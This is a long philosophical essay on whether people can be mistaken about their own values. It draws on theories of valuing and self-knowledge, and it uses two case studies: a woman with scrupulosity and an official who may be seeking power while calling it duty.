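# Can people be mistaken about what they value?

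## What does it mean to value something, and to be wrong about it?

People often say that they value things such as honesty, their children, or a free press. Others usually take their word for it, and philosophers call the special standing of what people say about themselves first-person authority. How far such statements deserve that trust is a question in both the philosophy of mind and moral psychology, the part of philosophy concerned with motives and character. Some of the statements are lies, but it is more puzzling that a person could speak sincerely about her own values and be wrong.

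Suppose a woman spends hours every evening going back over her day, checking whether she exaggerated to a colleague or kept change she wasn't owed. She rereads old messages looking for untruths, confesses tiny ones to her husband, and starts again when the relief wears off. She says she does this because honesty matters to her. A clinician would suspect scrupulosity, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder in which the intrusive thoughts, or the repeated acts that briefly relieve them, concern morality or religion.

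Another example is an official who has run the same public body for many years. He has postponed his retirement three times, keeps able deputies away from the work that would prepare them to replace him, and reacts badly to any talk of a successor. He says he stays out of duty, because the institution would suffer without him, and he believes this.

Neither of them is lying. Whether either is mistaken, and about what exactly, depends on what it is to value something.

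### A working description of valuing

Loosely, to value something is to have a lasting attitude of treating it as important. Philosophers disagree about what that attitude consists of, but they mostly agree that motivation, emotion, planning and judgement normally come with it. Someone who values opera, for example, wants to go, has feelings about it, plans her month around it and thinks it worth the trouble.

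Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, uses a more exact list by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. For Scheffler, a person who values opera believes that it is good or worthy. She is prone to a range of emotions about it, such as ecstasy at the end of a Wagner cycle or disappointment when bad weather stops a performance. She experiences those emotions as fitting, unlike someone who weeps in the third act and is embarrassed about it. And she treats facts about opera as reasons when she decides what to do. The list doesn't include planning, but planning follows naturally from the last item. Zhang writes in *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur* that people typically take a stand towards something that matters to them by making plans to obtain it and acting on those plans.

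Valuing something requires an attitude that lasts. Zhang imagines a woman, Peta, who thinks ice cream sandwiches perfectly good and is eating one with excitement, but only because her friends have bet that she would. Without the bet, she would hardly ever bother to eat one. She wants the sandwich and judges it good, but it seems too much to say that she values it. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, describes valuing as an attitude that underlies stable tendencies to feel, act and deliberate across time and circumstances.

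Not every lasting pattern of feeling amounts to valuing something. A man may be reliably irritated by his father's humming for thirty years without caring about humming. Craciun (2024), in *What is the role of affective forecasting in knowing what we value?*, takes this example from the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who concludes that the person must also see the object as important.

We are also concerned here only with valuing a thing for itself, not as a means. Kubala's test is that people who value something only as a means would give it up without any sense of loss if they could get the same benefits another way. We can therefore ask how the official would feel if a successor did the job just as well. Relief would fit his account of himself. He might instead feel desolate, which would at least need explaining, although a man can serve from duty and still mourn the end of his working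 life.

Philosophers disagree about which of these elements are essential. T. M. Scanlon, whose definition Craciun quotes, holds that to value something is to take oneself to have reasons for certain positive attitudes and actions towards it. This definition leaves out feelings. Craciun and many others think that a person without the feelings does not value the thing. In most people, the elements usually occur together, and the dispute makes no practical difference. It matters for people like the woman and the official, who clearly have some of the elements but may lack others.

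### Three meanings of "her values"

Tappolet and Rossi (2015), in *What is value?*, observe that people use the word "value" both for what they deem good, such as knowledge or justice, and for the ideals that guide them. Here, a person's "values" can mean three things: what is in fact valuable in her life, what she believes to be valuable, and what she values. An *evaluative belief* is a belief that something is good, valuable or required, whether or not the person who holds it acts on it.

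A person can believe that something is valuable without valuing it. In an example Kubala takes from Svavarsdóttir, someone judges the Icelandic sagas to be great literature but has no emotional or practical investment in them. Zhang describes a music lover who studied death metal at college, went to several concerts, and accepts that the genre has real musical merit. There is nothing wrong with her for deciding that it isn't for her because the headaches are not worth it. Kubala's explanation is that there is in principle no limit to how many things a person can recognise as worthwhile, but valuing them takes time and feeling, which are limited.

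Kubala thinks that people can also value something without believing it valuable. In his example, Rafael considers professional sport a waste of time. Then he lives in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the German players, and is frustrated when Spain scores in the final. Asked whether following football is a worthy pursuit, he still says no. Kubala concludes that Rafael values football anyway. A doubter could answer that Rafael values the excitement in the city, which he may well think is a good thing. Kubala admits that possibility and suggests watching what Rafael does once the tournament is over.

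"Honesty is good" is a claim about honesty, while "I value honesty" is a claim about the speaker. The belief that one values honesty is a *self-attribution*, a belief about one's own mind, and sincerely stating it is an *avowal*. If the scrupulous woman died tomorrow, "honesty is good" would be as true as before, but whether she values honesty depends entirely on facts about her. People often blur this distinction by saying "I really value honesty" to praise honesty or promise it, without meaning to describe themselves. Some apparent mistakes about values may therefore not be mistaken self-attributions. A politician who says "we value our teachers", for example, may be praising teachers without having considered whether he values them.

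### Ways for words and values to come apart

*Self-descriptive error* is being wrong about whether one values something. Suppose a man sincerely says that he values an old school friendship, but he never calls, feels lighter when the friend cancels dinner, and feels nothing at the news that the friend is moving abroad. He is right that the friendship is a good one to have, but wrong that he values it. People can also value something while believing that they don't. If someone had asked Rafael, halfway through the tournament, whether he cared about football, he might have laughed and said no. If he had never considered the question, he would have been ignorant of what he valued, which is a lesser failing than holding a false belief about it.

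An *evaluative error* is a mistake about the worth of the thing valued. A manager might value long hours at the desk for their own sake, admire them in others and feel ashamed of leaving at five. If long hours have no worth in themselves, he is making an evaluative error, even though he describes himself accurately when he says "I value long hours".

A person can lie about what she values without being mistaken about it. A job applicant who tells the panel that she loves teamwork, knowing that she works alone whenever she can, has a true belief about herself and hides it. The scrupulous woman and the official are not hiding a true belief about themselves, so nobody can settle their cases by asking them to be frank.

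Weakness of will looks more like self-descriptive error from the outside. Kubala mentions a viewer who thinks a trashy television show is wasting his time, believes he ought to be doing other things, and watches it anyway. Suppose one of those things is learning Greek. How he spends his evenings suggests that he doesn't value Greek, but he winces at the unopened textbook, makes new study plans each Sunday, and is annoyed with himself when he doesn't follow them. These are signs that he does value it and fails to act on it. No one can say precisely how many years this must go on before the better verdict is that he only likes the idea of knowing Greek.

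People's values also change. A student may live for her debating society at twenty and see no point in it at forty. If she says at twenty that she values it and at forty that she doesn't, both statements are true when she makes them. The change can also be slow and deliberate. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) describes the aspirant, a person working to acquire a value that she does not yet fully have. She might struggle to stay interested in a kind of music or a religion that will later come naturally to her. If she says "I value this music", her statement is not yet fully true, but it seems harsh to call it an error.

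It can be very hard to tell afterwards whether someone's values changed or whether they were wrong about them. Craciun discusses Krista Lawlor's example of Katherine, who lingers over her son's outgrown clothes, remembers how a newborn feels in her arms, and notices something like envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. In *Affective Forecasting and Substantial Self-Knowledge*, Tooming and Miyazono (2023) extend the story. Katherine concludes that she values having another child, has one, and feels none of the joy she expected. "That's not what I wanted", she says. In their view, her disappointment defeats her earlier belief and suggests that she had valued having another child only shallowly or not at all.

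Craciun draws a more cautious conclusion. If later evidence defeats Katherine's belief, she is no longer justified in holding it, but it may still have been true when she formed it. She may have changed in the meantime. Craciun also points out that many other things affect a mother's reactions to a baby, including money, her mental health, whether she is raising the child alone, and whether she has had to give up a career. If Katherine is disappointed, she might have valued having the child and now be exhausted. One bad outcome does not show that she was wrong about what she valued, and the same caution applies to the woman who checks and to the official who stays.

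### Two separate questions

These distinctions leave two questions. The first is whether people are ever wrong about what they themselves value, in cases that can't be explained by lying, weakness of will or a change in their values. The second is whether such errors, if they occur, show that valuing something is a different state from believing it valuable.

People could be wrong about what they value even if valuing something is just believing it valuable. Michael Smith once held that view, writing, in words Kubala quotes, that "valuing is believing valuable". Someone who agrees with Smith can accept every case of self-descriptive error and reply that people also misjudge what they believe. On that view, the man with the school friend thinks he believes the friendship is valuable, but he doesn't believe it. Zhang's music lover, by contrast, knows exactly where she stands on death metal,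 yet if Zhang describes her correctly, she believes it is valuable without valuing it. A single clear case like hers would count against Smith even if nobody ever misdescribed their own values.

### Why values are harder to know than beliefs about the weather

People are rarely wrong about whether they believe that it is raining. In *Knowing Yourself*, the philosopher Quassim Cassam (2014) calls this trivial self-knowledge and contrasts it with substantial self-knowledge, such as knowledge of one's character, values, emotions and abilities. In a New York Times column, *Know Thy Self* (2014), he remarks that people outside philosophy find it hard to see why philosophers are more interested in the trivial kind. Cassam gives ten marks of the substantial kind. Several of them, as Craciun reports, concern error: it is always possible, familiar obstacles such as self-deception (holding a false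 belief against the evidence because one is motivated to hold it) make it more likely, and a spouse may be better placed to judge. Others are that substantial self-knowledge takes evidence and effort. The difference between the two kinds is one of degree, and by these marks knowledge of one's own motives seems to lie towards the substantial end.

A person asked whether she believes that it is raining can answer by looking out of the window to check the weather. Considering the thing itself is a less direct guide to what she values, and an unreliable one. Thinking hard about whether honesty is good may tell her that it is, but not whether she would mind deceiving someone. *Self-Knowledge and Its Limits*, a review essay that is otherwise severe on Cassam, grants him this point and gives the example of a woman who weighs up her career and judges it satisfying, but remains dissatisfied.

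So she has to go by other evidence, which is often ambiguous. Cassam recalls that the British politician Tony Benn asked himself in an early diary, "Am I a socialist?" Benn could not have answered by checking off doctrines he accepted, because the question was also about what he cared about and how he was inclined to think. His conduct would not have settled it either. Friedrich Engels drank heavily and lived very well, yet it would be absurd to deny that he was a socialist. Cassam thinks people infer their values from what he calls internal promptings, the thoughts, feelings and imaginings they notice in themselves, with some help from behaviour. Such an inference can fail because the promptings are few or because the person misreads them. Cassam's invented character Woody, who labels every file and suffers over his teenagers' bedrooms, wonders whether he is merely fastidious or has obsessive-compulsive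 disorder, and either could explain his irritation at a messy desk.

Not every value is hard to recognize in oneself. Cassam allows that a parent can know she loves her child without having to infer it, and many statements people make about their own values are probably just as easy to make and as unlikely to be wrong.

Gertler, in *Critical notice of Quassim Cassam, Self-Knowledge for Humans*, doubts that the contrast is as sharp as Cassam needs. Cassam himself accepts that people can be wrong about trivial matters too, as when someone orders chocolate ice cream and realises, when it arrives, that she wanted vanilla. If nearly all self-knowledge is fallible and inferential, those features cannot distinguish the substantial kind. Gertler finds one difference that may survive, since a person's picture of herself is more likely to interfere with substantial self-knowledge. People can care a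 great deal about being honest or public-spirited, as few do about preferring vanilla, and that gives them a reason to interpret the evidence in their own favour. The official has an obvious motive to do so, since a man who has thought of himself for decades as a public servant will not readily conclude that he likes being in charge. The woman's motive is harder to identify. She wants to be honest, but she spends her evenings suspecting that she is not, so she seems unlikely to deceive herself in a flattering way.

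## Does a person with scrupulosity value what she says she values?

The woman who spends her evenings searching for small lies says that she checks because honesty matters to her. This is a claim about both what she values and why she acts. In *Clean Hands?* (2019), their book on scrupulosity, Summers and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, philosophers at Duke University, argue that people like her act mainly to soothe their own anxiety. If so, she is wrong about her motive, the desire or aim that explains what she does, but she could still be right about her values.

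### Two clinical cases

Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) affects about 2 per cent of adults, according to *From Doubt to Direction*, a 2025 paper on scrupulosity in young people. Clinicians call its intrusive thoughts obsessions and the acts that relieve them compulsions. Some compulsions are mental, such as counting or silent prayer. Under the standard psychiatric definition, given in *Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry*, compulsions aim to reduce distress or prevent some dreaded event, and are either clearly excessive or have no realistic connection with that aim.

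Scrupulosity has no entry of its own in the diagnostic manual. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast episode *Is It Possible to Be Too Good?*, clinical psychologist Laura Crosskey says it can be part of OCD and that she has also seen it in schizophrenia.

In *Clean Hands?*, Summers and Sinnott-Armstrong start from short case histories in the psychiatric literature. Birondo (2020) quotes two of them in a review with the same title. One patient keeps thinking that a supermarket cashier may have undercharged him. He takes his receipts home and checks them item by item, even when they run to hundreds of dollars. He keeps some for months, hoping the urge will fade and he can throw them away.

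The other patient was in agony on museum visits with her parents, because she thought that the people in the paintings were graven images and that looking at them was as bad as building a golden calf. When her parents objected to her behaviour, she misled them by pretending to look at the art while looking only at the frames, but her agony was about the paintings.

Anyone might check a large receipt once, but Summers and Sinnott-Armstrong explain the repeated checking by traits that also occur in healthy people but are stronger in scrupulosity and reinforce one another. These patients are perfectionists who hold themselves to standards that nobody could meet. They also have chronic doubt and cannot bear to leave it unresolved. Crosskey points out that nobody can be certain of having clean hands or of never having hurt someone's feelings.

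The last trait is moral thought-action fusion, treating a bad thought as close to a bad act. Summers gives the example of someone who thinks about bumping into another person and is as upset with himself as if he had done it. Psychologists distinguish this from the belief that thinking about an accident makes it more likely to happen.

*Obsessional Cognitive Styles In Scrupulosity And Contamination OCD* (Siev, Berman and colleagues, 2025) tested how far these ways of thinking are specific to scrupulosity. It compared 29 people whose main problem was scrupulosity with 20 whose main fear was contamination and 19 healthy people. The scrupulous group scored highest on moral thought-action fusion, on beliefs about the importance of controlling one's thoughts, and on feelings of responsibility, although their illness was no more severe than the contamination group's. Both patient groups were less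 tolerant of uncertainty than the healthy group, and about equally so. Doubt therefore seems to belong to OCD in general, while the moral weight given to thoughts seems more distinctive of scrupulosity. The groups were small, and the scores were self-reported.

### The argument that the motive is relief

In *Why won't the sin wash away?*, Summers sets out the argument for a general audience. On this account, a person first feels an anxiety that persists even when there is no danger worth worrying about. She looks for an explanation and settles on one that reassurance can't easily rule out, such as having offended somebody or having prayed with the wrong intention. Anxiety narrows her attention to this one possibility. She then does something within her control, such as repeating a prayer eighteen times, and feels better for a while.

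The relief makes her likely to do the same thing next time. Behavioural psychologists call this negative reinforcement, and *Biological, Psychosocial, and Microbial Determinants of Childhood-Onset Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder*, a 2025 review, describes it as maintaining compulsions. In Summers's account, the need for relief also comes to shape what she thinks she ought to do. Her remaining anxiety makes her think she must pray again, and she would stop thinking so if the anxiety went away.

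Summers imagines a waiter who keeps checking that no solvents from the storeroom have got into the food. He can defend each check, because poisoning a customer would be terrible. But it was almost impossible for the solvents to get there, and he could have spent the time talking to a lonely diner or helping a parent with unruly children. A moral judgement has to take account of the low risk and the other good he could do, and the waiter's does not. In *Clean Hands?*, another review of the book, Huang reports that Summers and Sinnott-Armstrong prefer to call these verdicts "Scrupulous judgements", since their real content may not be moral at all.

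According to Summers, a person can be anxious about a hard decision and still think about it well. Anxiety impairs her moral judgement when it determines which considerations count and when she has done enough.

The patients may still believe what they say. One of the book's cases, a man known as Big John, arrives late for work because he greets everyone he meets on his way into a large office building. He says he does this because of the commandment to love his neighbour. On the podcast, Summers suggests how John could have come to believe that he must greet everyone. John feels anxious, guesses that he has failed to show love to his neighbours, greets them all and feels better. He takes the relief as evidence that his guess was right. After enough mornings like this, he may genuinely believe that it would be immoral to walk past anyone. Sinnott-Armstrong is less sure, and says that whether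 people with scrupulosity really believe their extreme moral claims is one of the big unanswered questions.

If Summers is right about John, a person can sincerely hold an evaluative belief that rests on a misreading of his own anxiety. John would then be wrong about why he greets people, but he could still care about his neighbours. Likewise, the woman could check in order to feel relief and still value honesty, just as a man who loves his wife might phone her every hour because he is afraid of being alone. The argument about relief concerns only her checking, so her claim to act from conscience is easier to refute than her claim to value honesty.

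### The argument that the value is real

On a rival reading, the disorder centers on something the person already cares about. Someone who didn't mind lying would have no reason to fear that she had exaggerated. The woman's checking would then express a real concern for honesty, which the illness has made repetitive and disproportionate. There is some evidence for the general idea. *Is OCD fuelled by a fear of the self?* (Jarrett, 2016) mentions earlier findings that people with OCD are more troubled by intrusive thoughts that seem to contradict a part of themselves they value.

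Relief is also weaker evidence of motive than it first appears. A mother who hears a thud upstairs is anxious until she goes up and sees that her child is all right, and then she is relieved. We wouldn't say she went upstairs to get that relief, because she was anxious out of care for the child. The psychiatric definition allows for compulsions of this sort too, since it includes acts aimed at preventing a dreaded event.

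Brown defends a version of this reading in *Can't Help but Help*, a 2023 undergraduate philosophy thesis. Brown imagines Dan, who gives a tenth of his income to charity each month because he cares about helping others. Dan also feels crippling guilt at the thought of missing a donation, and giving is the only way he knows to relieve it. Brown starts from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's view that people deserve praise for doing the right thing for the right reasons, and more praise the more they care. This view seems to imply that Dan's compulsive gifts deserve more praise than ordinary ones. Brown rejects that result because it would make illness a moral advantage, and revises the view so that compulsive and ordinary good deeds deserve equal praise when both the deeds and the compulsion accurately reflect the person's real values.

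Brown's example shows that compulsion and genuine concern can go together, but not how often they do, because Brown stipulates that Dan cares. Sinnott-Armstrong describes a more troubling case, a donor who gives away a hundred dollars a day, feels guilty for not giving two hundred, and keeps giving even when his family has lost its home and is living in a car. He may have started with the same concern as Dan, but it is now hard to see his gifts as a response to anyone's needs.

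### One evening, two explanations

Suppose the woman told a colleague that a job had taken her all day, when it had taken five hours. At nine that evening she feels uneasy, goes back over the conversation and finds the remark. She rereads their messages, confesses to her husband, feels better and turns on the television. By eleven the unease is back and she starts again.

If she wants relief, she felt uneasy first and then blamed the remark. That would explain why she confesses to her husband, whom she hadn't misled, while the colleague still has the wrong idea. It would also explain why she stops when she feels better, although nothing about the remark has changed. If she is motivated by honesty, the remark alarmed her because it was untrue. Her illness exaggerates the alarm and keeps setting it off, and she tells her husband because that is the closest she can get to putting things right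 at that hour.

A person with scrupulosity stops her compulsive behaviour once her anxiety falls, even though the moral risk is the same as before. This is some evidence that she values relief rather than doing right, but it isn't decisive, because most people use a feeling of having done enough as a sign that they have. An accountant stops checking her figures when she feels sure of them, but she still cares whether they are right.

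A better test would separate relief from honesty. Suppose a sedative would calm the woman at once but leave the colleague misinformed, while a short message would correct the colleague but leave her anxious until morning. If she regularly takes the sedative and forgets the message, she probably wanted relief. If she sends the message and accepts the anxiety, she cares about honesty to some extent. The test would need an untruth worth correcting, because a calm and honest person might reasonably let "all day" pass.

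Her conduct outside the obsession matters too. She might tell a customer about a fault in a product even though keeping quiet wouldn't make her anxious, or she might lie to her husband about how long she has been checking. If, after successful treatment, she no longer rereads her messages but still hands back extra change and dislikes deceiving people, it is natural to think she valued honesty all along, though treatment may change what people value. A trial described in FindATrial's *Using Acceptance and Commitment Therapy to help religious OCD* offers people with scrupulosity a therapy that encourages them to act on their values. It will measure their symptoms and the treatment's safety and feasibility, but not what they go on to care about.

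It may also be that the woman values something close to honesty, perhaps being blameless. *Clean Hands*, another review of the book, by Radden, reports the book's claim that people with scrupulosity feel more responsible for protecting themselves than for preventing harm to others. Suppose someone else has already told the colleague how long the job took. A person who cared only that the colleague knew the truth would be satisfied, but a person who wanted to be blameless would still need to confess. If the woman would still need to confess, "I value honesty" is a self-descriptive error, though a small one and easy to make.

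*Deontological Guilt Differentially Affects Moral Behaviour* (Panasiti, Mancini and colleagues, 2026) reports an Italian experiment that bears on the difference between minding harm and minding guilt. Twenty people with OCD and twenty without it played an online card game. An opponent, in fact a computer, picked one of two cards, and only the participant could see whether it was the winning card. The participant then reported the result, and could lie either to take the money or to give it away. During the game, participants saw neutral faces, sad faces meant to arouse guilt about hurting someone, or angry and disgusted faces meant to arouse guilt about breaking a rule.

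With the sad faces, participants in both groups told fewer selfish lies and more generous ones. The angry faces had no comparable effect, and the groups did not differ reliably in how often they lied. They differed only when the researchers took into account each person's own ratings of how guilty the faces made them feel. Stronger guilt about rules was associated with fewer selfish lies among people without OCD, but with more among people with OCD.

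If that result is sound, the strength of a patient's guilt is a poor measure of how honestly she will behave. But the experiment was small, and the researchers did not select patients for scrupulosity. They also print the same negative estimate for both groups but describe the effects as opposite, so the size of the effect in the patients is unclear.

### Does her conduct express her true values?

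What she values also affects how far we may blame her. Suppose she checks messages throughout her daughter's school play. According to *deep-self theories* of responsibility, people deserve praise or blame only for actions that come from their deep self, roughly what they truly value. These theories explain why we hesitate to blame an addict who hates his craving, since the craving moves him to act but does not reflect what he truly values. They treat *ego-dystonic* compulsions, which a person experiences as alien to her values, in the same way.

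In the book and again in *Scrupulosity and Moral Responsibility* (2022), Summers and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that *ego-syntonic* scrupulosity, which the patient experiences as fitting her values, is a problem for deep-self theories. Some patients identify with their condition and think they are right to pray or check for hours. Their cares seem to belong to their deep selves, so on a deep-self theory they should be fully responsible when they neglect their families. Yet they do not seem to be. Summers and Sinnott-Armstrong prefer theories on which responsibility depends on the ability to recognise and respond to reasons, since anxiety damages that ability whether or not the patient approves of the result.

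This argument is hard to reconcile with their claim about relief. It works only if the mother missed the play because of what she truly values. If she was mainly seeking relief, a deep-self theorist can reply that she missed it because of a need she doesn't value and may not know about. On that theory, she would then be at least partly excused, as the addict is. Summers and Sinnott-Armstrong could answer that she approves of her checking. But she approves of it as a way of being honest, and on their own account it is mostly a way to get relief.

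The two claims can be made compatible. Motives can be mixed, and the claim about relief is only that it is the main one. The objection also remains strong against any theory that counts an action as the agent's own whenever she endorses it, however badly she understands it. It is less strong against a theory based on what actually moved her.

Birondo complains that the book's criticisms concentrate on two articles from the 1970s, one by Harry Frankfurt and one by Gary Watson, who connects valuing with judgements about what is good. Newer theories have more ways to respond. David Shoemaker's *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), reviewed by Talbert (2016), distinguishes several kinds of responsibility. We may admire or despise people for their character, criticise their judgement, or be angry at their lack of regard for others. Shoemaker thinks that ego-syntonic scrupulosity does not rule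 out responsibility for character. On such a view, missing the play could reveal something about the mother's character, and whether she could have weighed her reasons any better would be a separate question.

It is also uncertain how many patients fit the description. Radden reports that the authors regard scrupulosity as often ego-syntonic. *Overvalued Ideas*, a 2026 review, describes the intrusive thoughts of OCD as typically ego-dystonic. It contrasts them with obsessive-compulsive personality disorder, a separate condition in which people are rigid and perfectionist and think their values justify being that way. Some of the patients who defend their scruples most wholeheartedly may be closer to that condition.

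### Treating someone who objects on moral grounds

A patient may refuse treatment because she thinks it would make her a worse person. Crosskey says some of her patients find it unthinkable to be less careful, and one compared the idea to static in the head. A therapist who overrides such a refusal seems to be imposing her own morality.

Summers and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that the therapist can appeal to the patient's own views. People with scrupulosity attend to one part of morality at the expense of others that they often recognise as important, so "their views become internally incoherent" (quoted in Radden). A patient may also have mistaken an ideal for a requirement. The therapist can point this out without saying how honest a person ought to be. Crosskey describes people so afraid of wronging their employers that they cannot work full time, or end up praying and crying under their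 desks. She says that paying so much attention to not robbing an employer will never help them avoid it.

*How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?* found something similar in another illness. Participants described anorexia as a way of acting on values such as control, but said it took them further from those values.

Huang objects that incoherence alone cannot justify treatment, since many people hold conflicting moral beliefs and nobody proposes to treat them for it. Huang suspects that the case for treatment really rests on the patient's pathological anxiety, and judging that anxiety pathological requires a standard that is not the patient's own. In *Clean Hands*, published in First Things, Shalom Carmy goes further and denies that anyone can diagnose or intervene in a person's inner life from a neutral position, because calling behaviour abnormal already assumes a view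 of how people should live.

These objections seem right about the limits of neutrality, but they don't refute the whole argument. A therapist who tells the woman that she is missing her daughter's childhood appeals to something the woman cares about. The appeal would fail if all her moral talk only disguised anxiety. So the case for treatment is strongest if patients have real values of their own, some of which the disorder prevents them from acting on.

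Radden's other criticisms apply to the whole theory. The theory's explanation relies mainly on anxiety, yet Radden finds too little in the book about how it feels to have that anxiety or to soothe it. This gap is serious because a woman who feels a pang about having deceived someone may behave the same way as a woman who feels a dread she can't name. Radden also notes that each case history is little more than a paragraph. We learn that a man keeps his receipts for months, but not how he treats people when no receipt is involved, which we would need to know to tell what he values.

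### Fearing that one wants what one abhors

The woman may be too quick to believe she holds a value. Other people with OCD suspect that they want things that horrify them. The book describes a father haunted by thoughts of molesting his baby when he changes her diaper. Others have sudden images of stabbing someone they love. In the simplest form of these *harm obsessions*, the person fears losing control. The IOCDF's *Moral Scrupulosity*, a page from a foundation for people with OCD, adds that when scrupulosity is also present, the deeper fear is that having such thoughts makes one a bad person.

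Sinnott-Armstrong points out that having a thought is very different from having a desire. Many of these patients are immediately repelled by what they imagine and feel no attraction to it. Most people have unwanted thoughts of this kind and forget them. The father can't forget his, and he treats it as information about himself. Doing so isn't usually foolish. If Cassam is right that people learn what they value partly from the thoughts and imaginings they notice in themselves, the father is applying a normal method to misleading evidence. His horror is better evidence of what he values than the thought is, but he overlooks it.

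Clinicians call such thoughts ego-dystonic, but a person can have an ego-dystonic thought and still have the desire it suggests. *Obsessionality & compulsivity*, a study of what the disorder is like for patients, defines an ego-dystonic thought or impulse as one that a person does not recognise as her own or that conflicts with her self-image, and adds that a self-image may be inaccurate. A man who prides himself on his gentleness might experience real anger as alien. The evidence in the father's favour is that nothing else in his feelings or conduct suggests the desire.

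Lai, Hauser and Huys (2025), in *Towards a computational account of egodystonia*, tried to produce this sense of conflict experimentally. They gave healthy volunteers a task in which they took actions and reported how they felt about them. People with more obsessive-compulsive traits reported more ego-dystonic experience. The feeling did not depend on whether rewards were available or on how often people acted. In a computational model of the task, it came from what people thought would happen if they did nothing.

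Lai and colleagues describe this as the first experimental evidence of induced egodystonia. Their published abstract doesn't give the number of volunteers or the size of the effects, and feeling at odds with oneself during a laboratory task is very different from being afraid of one's own child's bath time. Still, the result suggests how someone could keep doing something she thinks is pointless. She doesn't have to want anything from the act if not doing it seems dangerous.

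Other researchers have studied the *feared self*, the kind of person someone is afraid of being or becoming. Jarrett (2005), in *OCD and fearing who you really are*, reports a questionnaire study by Sue Ferrier and Chris Brewin of 24 people with OCD, 21 people with anxiety and 16 healthy people. Those with OCD were more likely to agree that some of their intrusive thoughts made them think they were bad people deep down. When asked to describe the person they feared being, people with OCD tended to describe someone bad, immoral or insane. The anxious group described someone fearful or hopeless, and the healthy group mentioned more general character flaws.

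Gabriele Melli and his colleagues later questioned 76 people with OCD in Italy, as Jarrett reports. Those who were more afraid of the kind of person they might be also had more repugnant thoughts and felt a greater need to control them, even after the researchers allowed for anxiety, depression and other obsessive beliefs. The study had no control group and measured everything at about the same time, so it cannot show whether the fear causes the thoughts or the reverse. Simply Psychology's *Feared Possible Selves, Mental Contamination, and OCD Symptoms* summarises a larger study of 417 outpatients, which was also cross-sectional and has the same limitation.

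*Negative self-schemas drive pathological doubt in OCD* suggests another explanation of the woman's evenings. It proposes that compulsions are a way of producing evidence to settle an uncertainty about oneself. On that view, she searches her messages to find out whether she is a dishonest person, and she never finishes because no number of honest messages can prove that she isn't. An answer would bring relief, but her aim would be neither relief itself nor respect for the colleague's right to the truth.

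Researchers disagree about whether these patients have a false belief about themselves. Ferrier and Brewin took patients' descriptions of the person they feared being as evidence of how they see themselves, and concluded that they regard their own characters as dangerous. But people can fear being dangerous without believing that they are. In *Key Learning Points* (2025), a handout for therapists and their clients, Aardema states that the feared self in OCD consists of doubt, not a stable negative belief. Aardema advises patients to recognise it as an illusion and stop engaging with it, because trying to disprove it keeps the question open. A British trial, registered with ISRCTN as *Core belief inclusive protocol in NHS Talking Therapies* (2026), will test whether adding work on patients' core beliefs about themselves improves the usual therapy, but it has no results yet.

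If Ferrier and Brewin are right, some patients describe themselves as worse than they are. But if Aardema is right, the father has no settled false belief about what he wants. By any ordinary standard, he knows that he does not want to hurt his daughter, but he cannot stop asking whether he does.

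## Can someone seek power and sincerely believe it is duty?

The official who has put off his retirement three times hardly ever asks himself what he wants, unlike the father who fears his own thoughts and cannot stop asking. The official says he stays because the institution would suffer without him, while his colleagues think he likes being in charge. They may be right, but people readily suspect anyone above them of ambition, and nobody can observe motives directly.

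Suppose a man runs a national archive and has put off retiring three times. The first time was after a flood, because nobody else knew the collection well enough to rescue it. The second time, the archive was about to move to a new building, and the third time, he distrusted the new minister. His reasons have grown weaker, though none is silly.

### Four officials with the same explanation

Four different men could say "I stay out of duty" in his position. A dutiful official stays because he thinks the archive needs him. He may be wrong about that and still be right about his own motive. A liar knows that he enjoys the position and talks about duty because it sounds better. A self-deceived official stays mainly to remain in charge and has plenty of evidence of this, but believes otherwise because he would hate it to be true. An official with mixed motives cares about both the archive and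 his position, whether or not he realises it.

They would probably react differently if a better-qualified successor applied, if the archive badly needed someone to spend two years sorting damaged records in a basement, or if a rival got the credit for the flood rescue.

| | A better successor appears | Duty requires obscure work | A rival gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutiful | Hands over, perhaps sadly | Goes to the basement | Feels hurt, but is glad about the records |
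| Liar | Blocks the appointment and knows why | Makes an excuse he doesn't believe | Congratulates the rival and plans to get even |
| Self-deceived | Finds faults in the successor and believes in them | Concludes sincerely that he is needed upstairs | Starts to worry about the rival's methods |
| Mixed motives | Wavers, and may go if the successor is clearly better | Goes if the need is great enough | Is pleased and envious at once |

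A lying official and a self-deceived one do much the same things. But the liar might laugh with his wife about the reasons he gives the board, while the self-deceived official gives her those same reasons and writes them in his diary.

An official who acts from duty can also look as if he is seeking power. He may object to a successor who is better on paper, and he is right to object if that successor is careless with fragile documents. It would be more suspicious if he found a new objection every time someone answered the last one.

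When someone has mixed motives, the accuracy of his explanation depends a lot on what he would have done from each motive alone. If he would have stayed just out of concern for the archive, "I stay out of duty" is incomplete but not false. If he would have left years ago had he not enjoyed running the place, it is misleading at best.

### Butler on honest men with a blind spot

In the 1720s the English bishop Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, described people much like the self-deceived official. His example is the biblical King David, who took another man's wife and had the husband killed. The prophet Nathan tells David about a rich man who stole a poor man's only lamb. David angrily says the thief must die, and Nathan answers, "Thou art the man." By then almost a year had passed, and nothing in the story suggests that David had felt any remorse. His evaluative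 beliefs were sound, since he knew at once that the theft was cruel, but he had failed to apply them to himself.

Butler traces such failures to people's fondness for themselves and to particular passions, such as ambition. Both affect what people attend to, and those who attend only to their own side will overlook even the plainest facts on the other. Thinking harder doesn't help them much, because they are looking for excuses to give, "not to others, but to themselves".

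An ambitious man may judge fairly about everything except what touches his ambition, even where his other interests are at stake. Observers who notice the inconsistency tend to decide that he is a fraud, but Butler thinks they are wrong, because "there is real honesty, so far as it goes". He adds that calling such a man a fraud makes him worse, because the man knows the accusation is not entirely true and so assumes that none of it is.

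Self-deception is also easier when duties are vague. It is hard for a thief to persuade himself that he hasn't stolen anything, but there is no rule for when harsh treatment of others becomes oppression, or for when the head of an archive should retire.

Butler's main evidence is that when we have heard only one side of a quarrel, we wait to hear the other, even if we trust the speaker not to lie, because we assume he may have deceived himself. Since we make this allowance for nearly everyone, Butler finds it astonishing that anyone should consider himself an exception. The habit suggests that people are biased about how well they have behaved. But they can have this bias without being wrong about what they value, and Butler's argument makes that further mistake likely only where admitting to the value would be embarrassing.

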